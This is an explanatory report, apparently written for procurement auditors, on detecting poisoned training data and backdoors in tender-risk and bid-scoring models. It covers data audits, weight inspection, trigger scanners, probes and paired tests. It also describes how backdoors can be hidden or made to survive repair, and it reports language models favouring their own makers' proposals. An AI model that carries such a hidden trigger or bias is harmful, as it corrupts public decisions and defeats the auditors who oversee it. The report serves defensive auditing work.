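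| How the auditor draws 500 files | Chance of including a poisoned record | Poisoned records in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 78% | 1.5 on average |
| Ten suppliers picked at random | 8% | Usually none |
| Ten suppliers, exactly one of them in the cartel | Over 99.9% | 7.5 on average |
| 20 files for each rare feature value | 100% | 20 |

Sampling by supplier works only if the auditor has some reason to pick the right suppliers, such as a tip-off or an existing investigation. An auditor can sample by rare value without already suspecting a supplier. This method also produces 20 files with the same code, and if reviewers find most of them irregular, as they probably would, that is very hard to explain as honest error.

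Oversight bodies can also read the files whose labels look odd given their features. In the ministry's dataset, 520 contracts have warning signs but carry the label "clean". Of these, 400 have ordinary codes and the rest are the 120 with the unusual code. Reading all 520 takes little more work than reading the random sample and covers every poisoned record.

A search for rare values would miss a trigger that combines common ones. With 25 features of ten values each, there are 30,000 possible pairs of values. Nobody can read 20 files for each pair, but a computer can count the labels for every pair.

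### Statistical tests

The simplest test is to count how often contracts with each code are labelled "irregular". Among the ministry's contracts with warning signs, 80% of those with ordinary codes have that label, compared with none of the 120 with the unusual code. If the code made no difference, the chance of this would be 0.2^120, effectively zero. The test needs only the dataset. But among thousands of values and pairs of values, some will look strange by luck, so an auditor should treat a hit as a reason to open the files.

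Outlier detection looks for records that lie far from others with the same label. The method in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) starts from a small set of trusted records. In procurement, these would be records that the oversight body has verified itself and that no contractor could alter. For each label, the method measures how far the trusted records lie from their neighbours and sets a cut-off distance that includes, for example, 99% of them. It then removes any new record that lies beyond the cut-off for its label.

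Outlier detection worked well against extreme poison. In a test on images of handwritten digits, an attack that added 20% poisoned records raised the model's error rate from 3.7% to 39.1%, and the best detector brought it back down to about 7%. But the attack was not designed to avoid detection, and its records looked quite unlike real ones. False labels on genuine records were harder to detect. In a spam test with 20% of records poisoned this way, outlier detection cut the error only from 18.0% to 14.9%, compared with about 11% for a model trained on clean data. Paudice and colleagues reported the error of the resulting models, not the share of poisoned records they caught.

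The ministry's poisoned records are of the kind that is harder to detect. With only two features, a "clean" contract with warning signs and a rare code would stand out. With 30 features, the other 28 would be ordinary and could easily keep it from standing out. A 99% cut-off would also flag about 400 sound records, and the auditor would have to read these to find out whether any of the 120 poisoned records had been flagged with them.

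Two further tests, spectral signatures and activation clustering, need the trained model as well as the data. They suit neural networks, which compute many intermediate numbers between input and output. The auditor runs every training record through the model, saves these numbers, and compares records that have the same label. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the numbers vary most and scores each record by how far it lies along that direction. Activation clustering sorts the records into groups and treats a small, separate group as suspicious. Both tests are based on the idea that the model uses the trigger to label poisoned records and ordinary features to label the others, so the intermediate numbers differ. The ministry's small model computes a score directly from the features, so it has no intermediate numbers to compare.

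Tests like these depend on assumptions about how poison affects a model. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that an attacker may find a way to break such assumptions, and they look for a test that does not need them.

### What the proof of detection establishes

The test compares two models, one trained on data known to be clean and one trained on the suspect data. The auditor runs the same new contract through both. For each model and each possible label, the auditor calculates a p-value, which is the share of records in that model's dataset whose own labels fit the model as badly as the possible label fits the new contract, or worse. Labels with a p-value above a chosen threshold form the model's prediction set. If the two prediction sets have no label in common, the test flags the contract.

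How well a label fits a contract can be measured by the probability that the model gives to that label. For a new rigged contract with warning signs and the unusual code, the clean model gives the label "irregular" a probability of about 81%, because 1,720 of the 2,120 contracts with warning signs in a correctly labelled version of the ministry's dataset are irregular. The poisoned model gives the same label a probability of 4%.

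| Model trained on | p-value of "irregular" | p-value of "clean" | Prediction set at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 6.25% | 1.95% | "irregular" |
| Poisoned labels | 0.95% | 6.25% | "clean" |

The sets do not overlap, so the test flags the contract. Both models give the set "irregular" for a contract with warning signs and an ordinary code, so the test does not flag it. With a threshold of 1%, the clean model's set would contain both labels and the test would miss the attack.

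If the two datasets were sound and independent, the prediction sets would share a label at least 0.95², or about 90%, of the time. The theorem shows that an effective attack leaves the sets with no label in common, which should otherwise be rare. However, Esfandiari and colleagues define an attack as effective when the poisoned model accepts only the attacker's label and the clean model rules that label out. An attack that lowered a rigged contract's score from 80% to 45% might not meet this definition, but it could still bring the contract under a ministry's threshold.

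The proof covers labelled data with a fixed list of possible labels, and attacks that insert a trigger into existing records. It assumes that the clean records are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The clean dataset is the hardest requirement to meet, and Esfandiari and colleagues do not know how much clean data an auditor needs. A ministry that already had 40,000 verified records would train on those. The test is more useful for yearly retraining, when last year's verified dataset can serve as the clean one. The test flags new inputs rather than training records, so the auditor needs a contract that contains the trigger.

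Esfandiari and colleagues tried the test on photographs and traffic signs:

| Data and attack | Poison rate | Attack success | Poisoned inputs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, visible patch | 0.002% | 69% | 48% | 0.4% |
| Photographs, visible patch | 0.01% | 98% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Photographs, visible patch | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Traffic signs, visible patch | 0.01% | 88% | 27.5% | 0.2% |
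| Traffic signs, visible patch | 1% | nearly 100% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Photographs, clean-label | 1.1% | 35% | 9% | 3% |

The patch attacks poisoned random images afresh in each pass through the data, so these percentages may not match the share of bad records in a fixed file. The misses at low poison rates are a concern because in some of those tests the attack was already working most of the time. At a false alarm rate of 3%, a ministry that scores 10,000 sound contracts a year would also get 300 false alarms. Procurement labels are much less certain than the labels on photographs, which would probably make the test less accurate.

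### From a decision back to the data

An auditor who already doubts a particular decision can look for the training records behind it. An influence estimate measures how much one decision would change if one training record were missing. The direct method is to remove a record, retrain the model and check whether the decision changes, but the ministry would have to retrain 40,000 times. Paudice and colleagues describe influence functions, which estimate the effect of each record without retraining. The auditor needs the dataset, the model's weights and the details of how the vendor trained the model. For a large neural network, the result is only approximate.

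Suppose a court finds that a contract was rigged, and the ministry's model had given it a score of 4%. Removing one of the 120 poisoned records from the training data would raise that score by only about 0.03 of a percentage point, because the other 119 would still keep it low. But removing any other record would change the score by less than a tenth as much. The 120 would therefore rank highest by their effect on the score, and the auditor would see that they all share a delivery code.

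To confirm the finding, the auditor removes all the records with that code and retrains. The score rises to 80%, the same as for any other contract with warning signs. Removing records at random is much less effective. If the auditor removed half of the dataset this way, about 60 poisoned records would remain and the score would rise only to about 7%. The auditor should therefore remove records in groups that share something, such as a supplier, a labeller or a feature value. The auditor then has to check the case files to determine whether the labels were false, since removing correctly labelled records can also change a score.

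Tracing backwards requires a decision that somebody knows to be wrong. This is a serious limit in procurement, where most cartels probably go undiscovered. Banerjee and Aarne consider it an open problem whether defenders can reliably find the responsible records in a large language model's training data, even when they know which bad behaviour to look for. However, they think this is more tractable than filtering out poison in general.

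### True labels and very large corpora

Most of these checks fail against clean-label poison. If the cartel carried out the 120 contracts honestly, the hashes and payments match and a blind reviewer agrees with every label. Counting labels by delivery code would still expose the pattern, and an influence estimate would rank those contracts highest. The auditor would then know that the model relies on a code any bidder can choose, which is a good reason to remove the code from the model whether or not anyone meant harm.

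The training data of large language models is hard to check because there is so much of it. Banerjee and Aarne consider a developer who trains a model on 100 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and filters out 99.9% of the poisoned text. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents, or about 287,000 tokens, in their experiments. To get that much past the filter, an attacker would have to plant a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the training data. The calculation assumes that the filter never removes good text. If it wrongly removed 1%, the developer would lose a trillion tokens.

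An auditor of Bulgaria's ODIS or a similar assistant will therefore learn little by sampling the base model's pretraining text, even if its makers provide it. Checking the fine-tuning data is a better use of time because there may be little enough for people to read. But reading it will only catch poison that a person can recognize.

### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one language model to another through data that appears to have nothing to do with the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

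1. The experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard any answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining numbers, without showing it the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

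Anyone who read the training file would see only numbers. In procurement, the risk would arise if a vendor used one language model to write example assessments and fine-tuned another on them. A bias towards a bidder might then pass to the second model through assessments that never mention that bidder. None of these experiments tested this, and a favourite animal is a much simpler trait than a preference for one firm's proposals.

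The effect depends on which models are used. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original experiments, a love of owls passed between models derived from the same base model, but not between models with different bases, such as from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Nief and colleagues found the effect with Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma 3, but not with Meta's Llama 3.1.

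Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It depended on LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The effect was weak when that set was very small or very large, and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the instructions that accompany every question. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same standing instruction as the training, and in 13% when the test left the instruction out. The original model's rate was 9%.

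Dubiński and colleagues' result is more worrying for an auditor, because they passed a backdoor from one model to another. They trained a teacher model to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name, then fine-tuned a student model on 90,000 of the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The student answered 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name in French, and none of those with a man's name. For women's names that the teacher had never seen in training, the rate was 20.2%.

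However, along with the numbers, this student received the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens at each step. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a student on the numbers alone, in a different set-up, they used 4.5 million sequences. An auditor should therefore ask whether the vendor trained on another model's probabilities as well as its text. Both experiments used LoRA, so they do not contradict the finding that full fine-tuning removes the effect.

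Other follow-ups suggest that testing the student for a suspected trait may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), training on numbers alone moved the image representations of 53 of 56 students closer to the teacher's trait. This happened even when the teacher hated the thing in question, although students of those teachers rarely named it as their favourite.

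Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects subliminal learning in a dataset. They add that poisoned data made by another method, Phantom Transfer, can get past defenders who know exactly what the attack targets.

Access to the teacher model, which wrote the training text, would help. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Nief et al., 2026) examined 102 teachers built on one small model, and found that the strength of a teacher's preference explained 74% of the variation in how their students ranked by the amount of preference transferred. For other student models, it explained only 12% to 44%. The paper also cites earlier research that stopped the transfer by ignoring, during fine-tuning, the tokens on which teacher and student would have made different predictions. Measuring the preference and identifying those tokens both require the teacher, so the provenance record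 for any machine-written text should name the exact model that wrote it, and the vendor should keep a copy of that model.

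## Inspecting the weights and architecture

A vendor that refuses to share its training data may still have to deliver the model, for example because the ministry runs it on its own computers. The auditor then has weight access (also called white-box access), meaning it can run the model while reading its weights and internal activity.

### Why the weights are not enough

The ministry's small tender-risk model has three weights: −4.6, 6 and −4.6. The first is the starting value for every contract and the last is the backdoor, but an auditor can tell them apart only with the architecture, which includes the formula, the order of the features, and the key that links a column of the table to the unusual delivery code. With these, the auditor can see directly from the weights that a code any bidder can pick cancels about three-quarters of the effect of the warning signs.

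A neural network may have millions of weights, and nobody can run it without knowing how they connect. A language model also needs its tokenizer, the table that splits text into tokens.

The architecture can also contain a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors in a network's standard components, such as its activation functions, instead of its data or weights. An auditor who loaded the weights into a clean copy of the standard architecture would miss such a backdoor, so the vendor has to supply the code that runs in daily use. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that a model's files can also contain malware planted by an attacker, which runs as soon as someone loads them. The auditor should scan the files before loading them.

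### Reading a tree-based model

Many models for tables consist of decision trees, whose yes-or-no questions people can read. Suppose the ministry's vendor had trained a single tree on the same 40,000 contracts. It would ask two questions:

1. Does the contract have warning signs? If not, the score is 1%.
2. If it does, does it have the unusual delivery code? If not, the score is 80%. If so, the score is 0%.

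The auditor looks for questions whose answer can move a contract across the ministry's 50% threshold. The question about warning signs and the question about the code can both do this. The first has an obvious justification, but the second has none, because a delivery method is no reason to ignore a single bidder and a steep price rise.

Common decision-tree software also stores the number of training records that reached the end of each branch. If the vendor left these counts in the file, the auditor would see 120 records beside the 0% and 2,000 beside the 80%. These counts provide almost the same evidence as counting labels in the dataset, which the vendor withheld. The auditor can then find those contracts in the ministry's archive and read the case files.

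Real models are larger. Boosted trees, such as XGBoost, add up the results of hundreds of small trees, so a backdoor can be spread across many of them. Suppose the vendor's model has 300 trees, and 46 of them contain a branch on the code that subtracts 0.1 from z. No single branch looks alarming, but together they subtract 4.6, which takes a contract with warning signs from 80% to 4%. The auditor should therefore add up the effect of each feature value across all the trees. With 25 features of ten values each, testing every value on 1,000 contracts means computing 250,000 scores, which an ordinary computer can do easily.

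Inspectors who can read the rules can also be certain that a feature has no effect on the score if it appears in none of them. Someone who can only submit test contracts can never be quite sure of this. Neural networks can rarely be read this way, because a single weight may contribute to every score.

### Searching for the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, looks for backdoors in image classifiers by trying to reconstruct the trigger. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) explain how it works in *Pick your Poison*. For each possible label, the defender searches for a small pattern that makes the model give that label to any image. Starting from a random pattern, the defender repeatedly uses the weights to calculate which changes to the pattern would make the label more likely, and makes those changes. An unusually small pattern is a warning, because a sound model should need a large one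 to give every image the same label, while a poisoned model may need only the trigger.

For a procurement model, the auditor would start with contracts known to be irregular and search for the smallest change that makes the model pass all of them. In a sound model with 30 features, that might require changing the number of bidders, the price rise and several other fields, while in the poisoned model changing one delivery code would be enough. The auditor should search only the fields that a bidder can set, since removing the warning signs themselves would also lower the score. Delivery codes need a different kind of search from pixels because they can't be changed by small amounts.

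The method has two known weaknesses. It looks for unusually small triggers, so an attacker can evade it with a large one, such as a faint reflection across the whole picture. The search can also find a pattern that nobody planted. In one of Lukas and Kerschbaum's tests, the reconstructed "trigger" looked like an aeroplane and made the model answer "airplane", which is closer to correct recognition than to a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call such accidental weaknesses "natural Trojans" and give the example of a model that associates cows with grass. A procurement model could similarly learn that contracts from one region are nearly always clean, which a bidder could exploit.

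Lukas and Kerschbaum reduce the problem of accidental weaknesses by first repairing a copy of the model. They train the copy further on a small set of trusted records, in a way that changes how it represents its inputs but largely preserves its accuracy. They then search for a pattern that causes errors in the original but not in the copy. Accidental weaknesses tend to be present in both, so the search mostly excludes them.

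### Hiding a backdoor or making it last

To measure how well this works, Lukas and Kerschbaum define a detection game:

1. A referee trains one model on clean data and another on data that includes some poisoned records.
2. A coin toss decides which model the defender receives.
3. The defender also receives a few trusted records with correct labels, but no training data.
4. The defender has to decide whether the model is poisoned.

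A defender who guesses will be right half the time. In their experiments, Lukas and Kerschbaum report a closely related score, the chance that a detector rates a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1. These are their results for a small visible patch as the trigger:

| Training images | Poisoned images | Attack success | Detection score |
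|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| 50,000 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| 1.23 million | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| 1.23 million | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

In the first row, five poisoned images were enough for an attack that usually worked, and the detector did barely better than chance. The detector was nearly always right in the last row, where the share of poisoned data was about the same as the ministry's 0.3%.

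Using little poison also makes the backdoor easier to remove. On the smaller dataset, repairing a model trained on 10 poisoned images reduced its accuracy by about one percentage point, compared with nearly two for a model trained on 2,000. On the larger dataset, an attack with a specially computed trigger almost escaped detection, with a score of 0.55, but repairing the model with trusted data equal to 2.5% of the training set cut the attack's success rate from 46% to 2%. Lukas and Kerschbaum found no attack through data alone that was both hard to detect and hard to remove.

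For the ministry, 2.5% would be 1,000 verified contracts. An oversight body could collect these contracts from the government's archive without the vendor's help, though verifying them would take time.

The trade-off constrained attackers much less when they controlled the training process. Lukas and Kerschbaum designed an attack that stores the backdoor in a small, random subset of the weights. The backdoor still worked at least 75% of the time after repair, and its detection score was no higher than 0.66. A vendor could carry out this attack, unlike a bidder or a labelling firm, so the results should reassure an auditor more about poisoned records than about a dishonest vendor. The results come from image classifiers, and the detection scores for the larger dataset rest on only a few models per setting.

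### Classifiers trained on other models

Auditors can also train a classifier on models instead of contracts. They collect many models of the same kind, some clean and some deliberately poisoned, and train the classifier to tell them apart by their weights. This method doesn't require a trigger or test inputs.

Comparing weights across models requires knowing the architecture, because the same weight must have the same role in every model. Even then, two networks that behave identically can have the same weights in different positions, because the units within a layer have no natural order. Sorting the weights before comparing them helps with this.

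The largest test of this idea was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. It started in 2019, and its final report is dated January 2026. Research teams submitted detectors, and the testers ran them on models the teams had never seen. The rounds covered images, text, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), malicious PDF files, network traffic and, towards the end, large language models.

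Reese and colleagues concluded that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has a reference set, but works much less well on large models. Trigger reconstruction requires more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from a single team.

Weight analysis might suit procurement, where a neural network for tabular data can be small enough for an oversight body to train hundreds of copies. But the oversight body would need realistic procurement data to train them on and would have to guess how the vendor trained the real model. The TrojAI detectors were extremely sensitive to training settings, such as the number of passes through the training data, so a vendor that used unusual settings could unintentionally make a detector unreliable. Adapting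 the methods from one field to another, such as from images to text, also required a lot of work.

TrojAI also tested a method for auditors who have only one model and no reference set. The auditor trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect model and compares their weights statistically. If the suspect model is poisoned, the students tend to differ from it.

Weak backdoors matter in procurement because a firm that bids for 50 contracts a year could profit from a trigger that works only some of the time. Reese and colleagues tested detectors developed for strong backdoors on models with weaker ones. For models that answer questions about a text, most detectors did almost as well as before, with a median drop in detection score of less than 0.05. Results for large language models varied much more. The four best detectors had perfect scores on strong backdoors, but on a set of 12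 models with weaker ones, the worst result was close to guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop is large enough that an auditor should ask which strengths of backdoor a detector was tested on.

### Scanning a language model

Reconstructing a trigger is much harder in a language model because the input is text. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² different triggers of five tokens, far too many to try. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, reduce the search by getting the model to reveal candidates. They found that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and will often reproduce them. Their scanner, which Microsoft published in February 2026, works in four steps:

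1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in those outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary questions and measures the model's reaction. A trigger tends to make the output less random and very different from the normal answer. It also changes the model's attention, meaning how much each token draws on the others: the tokens of the question largely ignore the trigger.
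4. It takes the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The scanner needs the weights to run the model, and it needs the architecture to find the attention values. It does not need the training data. Knowledge of what the backdoor does is needed only in the last step, where someone has to decide what counts as a substantial change.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these models (88%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found a working trigger in five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of raising no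 false alarms on 13.

Triggers are often imprecise, so the auditor doesn't need to recover the exact phrase. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different words could also activate backdoors, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

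To use the scanner on a model that scores proposals, an auditor would have to adapt the last step, for example by adding each candidate phrase to 50 weak proposals and checking whether their scores rise. Nobody has reported testing this. A model that always gives top marks when the trigger is present resembles the fixed-sentence case, but its normal output may be a single digit, which leaves less randomness for the trigger to remove. The outputs of the first step might contain text from rivals' bids, so the auditor should treat them as confidential.

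Triggers based on meaning are a more serious problem. A backdoor might respond to any proposal that mentions a family-owned firm, however it is worded. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model with this kind of backdoor would leak it. The trigger was an obsessive interest in the Harry Potter franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. This tested only the scanner's premise. The full scanner prompts the model differently and tries many more settings.

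Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for a backdoor's trigger when they already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A procurement auditor would also know roughly what behaviour to look for, such as an inflated score for a weak bid, but this may not be enough to find a trigger based on meaning.

Bullwinkel and colleagues considered only backdoors introduced by fine-tuning. An auditor of Bulgaria's ODIS could try the scanner on its language model if the files were available, but a negative result would be weaker evidence against poisoning during pretraining. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

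### Reading internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. At a chosen layer, it takes the numbers the model computes for an input, multiplies each by a weight, and adds them up. If the total is high, the probe classifies the backdoor as active. The auditor needs the architecture to know where the layers are and which numbers to read.

The TrojAI testers trained probes on poisoned 32-layer language models to distinguish inputs that activate the backdoor from ordinary ones. Taking the best probe for each backdoor, the median detection score, measured as before, was 0.993 and the average was 0.935. Performance generally levelled off after the fourth layer, so the signal appears well before the model computes its answer. Scores depended heavily on how the attacker trained the backdoor. The average was 0.998 when the malicious response came immediately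 after the trigger in the training examples, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text.

A probe might detect only the trigger word, in which case the auditor would learn nothing about the model's behaviour. To check for this, the testers put a harmless false trigger into the clean examples. The probes then performed no better than chance at the model's input, but still did well at later layers.

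The testers knew the triggers, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no examples of the backdoor in action to train a probe on. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work that partly avoids this problem. Researchers trained probes on generic pairs of contrasting texts that did not contain the trigger, and the probes still detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with scores above 0.99. However, researchers had backdoored these models for the purpose, and an attacker who knew about the probe might train the model to evade it.

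A probe is therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use than for approving it beforehand. A ministry could run one on every proposal and send those it flags to a human evaluator. Nobody would need to find the trigger in advance, but the probe would have to work on long technical proposals.

Finding a signal inside the model also doesn't prove that the signal affects the decision. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when they met a trigger. Some internal features distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, but did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain other features could stop it. An auditor who finds that part of a model responds to one bidder's proposals should turn that part off and score the proposals again. If the scores stay the same,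 the model may recognise the bidder without favouring it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls how a model is trained can plant backdoors that no test can detect in a practical amount of time. Like much of cryptography, the proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in practice.

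The theorem has little relevance to bidders and labelling firms, because they do not control the training, and backdoors planted through records alone often leave traces that the methods above can find. It also doesn't imply that most backdoors are undetectable, or that a dishonest vendor would have the skill to build one that is. The vendor might not need an undetectable backdoor, since the attack that Lukas and Kerschbaum hid in a subset of the weights was already hard to detect.

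The theorem does rule out a general certificate. If the vendor controlled the training, no current or future scan can prove that the model is free of backdoors.

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Lukas and Kerschbaum note that nobody knows how well such backdoors survive repair, and Reese and colleagues say that work by Goldwasser and colleagues helped make repair look like a practical alternative to perfect detection. A ministry could therefore use verified records to repair a model whether or not a scan finds anything. Evidence suggests that this removes most backdoors planted in image classifiers through data alone. Backdoors in language models are harder to remove. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, one of which made them harder to detect.

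## Testing a model that can only be queried

Some vendors keep the model on their own servers and let the ministry only submit contracts and receive scores. The auditor is then limited to the same access, called query access or black-box access. The auditor should ask for the numerical score as well as the verdict. If the model flags contracts at a risk threshold of 50%, a hidden preference that lowers one firm's risk from 45% to 20% would not change which contracts are flagged.

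### Accuracy on trusted reference data

The simplest test is for the oversight body to submit contracts it has verified itself and count the model's errors. Overall accuracy is a poor measure for detecting the ministry's backdoor, which lowers it by only 0.3 of a percentage point. About 5% of the ministry's contracts are irregular, so a model that classified every contract as clean would be right about 95% of the time.

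The auditor should therefore count errors separately for irregular and clean contracts. OECD's *Anti-Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026) cites research on 1.54 million Mexican contracts that reported accuracy this way, with 88% for corrupt contracts and 94% for the rest. The next step is to break the errors down by supplier. Suppose the ministry's auditor has verified 210 irregular contracts, in the same proportions as the training data:

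| Who won the irregular contracts | Contracts | Missed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| The four cartel firms | 12 | 12 (100%) |
| All other suppliers | 198 | 38 (19%) |

The 38 contracts have no warning signs, so even a sound model would miss them. If the model had the same 19% chance of missing each of the cartel's 12 contracts, it would miss all 12 less than once in 100 million tries.

However, the auditor may not know that the four firms belong together. Each firm has only three contracts in the table, and a sound model would miss all three 0.7% of the time. If 50 suppliers had three irregular contracts each, there would be a 30% chance that a sound model would miss all three for at least one supplier. Ownership records or a tip-off can give the auditor a reason to group firms before counting the misses.

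Models that score bids are harder to test this way because there may be no correct answer. Supply Chain Now describes a study in the *Journal of Business Logistics* that compared language models with experienced evaluators on 123 proposals from 31 public procurements in Ohio. The article warns that a model can be very good at checking whether suppliers meet the minimum requirements but much less reliable at choosing the best one. A disagreement with the evaluators could therefore result from an ordinary weakness in the model or a mistake by the evaluators, rather than from poisoning.

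### Paired tests

In a paired test, the auditor submits the same bid twice with one thing changed, usually the bidder's identity, and checks whether the outcome changes. The auditor doesn't need to know the right score.

Comparing suppliers' success rates on real bids is less informative, because the bids themselves differ. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study of hiring models in which a widely used measure of this kind, the adverse impact ratio, was too imprecise to support strong conclusions. The researchers instead used paired tests, changing only names and pronouns.

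The auditor has to change the firm's identity everywhere it appears in the bid. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) replaced the advertiser's name in the title, description and web address of each advert. A bid can also identify a firm by its registration number, address or staff. If the model is allowed to consider past performance, the auditor should give both versions of the bid the same history.

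When a model compares several bids at once, their order matters. In an informal blog post, *LLMs Play Favorites*, Pinkowish gave four language models identical proposals under the names of four AI companies, in more than 5,000 runs. Each position should have won 25% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first proposal 33% of the time and the last 37%. Both OpenAI models strongly favoured OpenAI, even when they had not been told who made them. Position could not explain this preference, because Pinkowish rotated the order. An auditor who compares two real bids instead of identical ones should repeat the test with the names swapped. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026) used this method to test 22 models on pairs of CVs.

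A few reversed decisions are no sign of poisoning, because even a sound model sometimes changes its answer for no good reason. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested 11 language models in 30 areas of use. Changing a cue about someone's authority, such as an analyst's credentials, reversed 5.8% of decisions on average, compared with 5.0% for changing how a case was framed and 2.2% for changing demographic details. In finance, authority cues reversed 22.6%.

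The auditor needs a baseline. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), on AI summaries of CVs, compared swaps between names from different demographic groups with swaps between names from the same group. With GPT-4o-mini, swaps across groups produced unusually large changes in the summaries' subjectivity only 3% to 6% more often than swaps within a group. With Google's Gemma and one pair of groups, the rate across groups was about twice the rate within them. Even then, the average change was zero, because increases and decreases cancelled out. An auditor who looked only at averages would have missed this instability. Counting the large changes would have revealed it, but the auditor would also have to check the direction of the changes to tell whether they showed favouritism.

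### What 12 changes out of 14 would show

Suppose the auditor submits 400 bids twice, once under the name of supplier A and once under the name of a comparable firm. The outcome differs in 14 pairs, and in 12 of these the difference favours A. The other 386 pairs contain no information about direction. If the model had no preference, each of the 14 would be equally likely to go either way, as with a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction, is

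p = 2 × (91 + 14 + 1) / 2^14 ≈ 0.013

where 91, 14 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get 12, 13 and 14 heads in 14 tosses. This is called an exact sign test. It assumes that the pairs are independent, so the auditor should use 400 different bids and not 400 rewordings of a few.

The result is fairly good evidence that something about A's identity improves its outcomes. The net gain is small, at 10 bids in 400 (2.5%), but it could be worth a lot to a firm that bids for large contracts.

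A higher score for A than for a comparison firm on identical bids would not show that anyone had poisoned the model, because A might simply be better known. In the advertising experiments, GPT-4o tended to judge otherwise identical adverts more favourably when they came from a large, well-known retailer than when they came from most of the others. The auditor can reduce this problem by comparing A with several equally well-known firms. The model might also be marking down the comparison firm rather than favouring A. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* describes research that found language models judge identical texts differently depending on the stated source, and suggests running each question with and without the source. If A's bids score the same with A's name as with no name, the model is probably penalising the comparison firm.

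The p-value of 0.013 is the chance of a result at least this uneven if the model has no preference, not the chance that the model is sound. The more suppliers the auditor tests, the more likely it is that at least one will produce such a result by chance. If the model is sound, that likelihood is about 23% with 20 suppliers. With 500, the auditor should expect six or seven such results.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of suppliers tested. For 20 suppliers, the threshold becomes 0.0025, so a p-value of 0.013 no longer passes. For 500, it becomes 0.0001, and even 14 changes out of 14 would narrowly fail.

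Because more queries are easy to run, the auditor can use the first round to find suspects and then test supplier A alone on new bids. This second test needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because the auditor chose A before seeing the new results. If 1,600 new pairs produced 56 changes and 48 of them favoured A, the same proportion as before, the p-value would be below one in ten million.

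A clean result would also have limits. A paired test that changes only names cannot find a backdoor that depends on something else.

### Varying rare feature values

Submitting ordinary tenders at random is an inefficient way to find a rare trigger. If the trigger occurs in one tender in 10,000, the chance of meeting it at least once in n queries is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

which reaches 95% at about 30,000 queries. If the model reads 200-page proposals, that is six million pages.

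An auditor may not notice the trigger even when a query contains it, because the ministry's backdoor changes the verdict only for contracts with warning signs, about one in 19. If the trigger appeared in one in 10,000 contracts, independently of the warning signs, the auditor would need about 565,000 random queries for a 95% chance of testing at least one contract with both.

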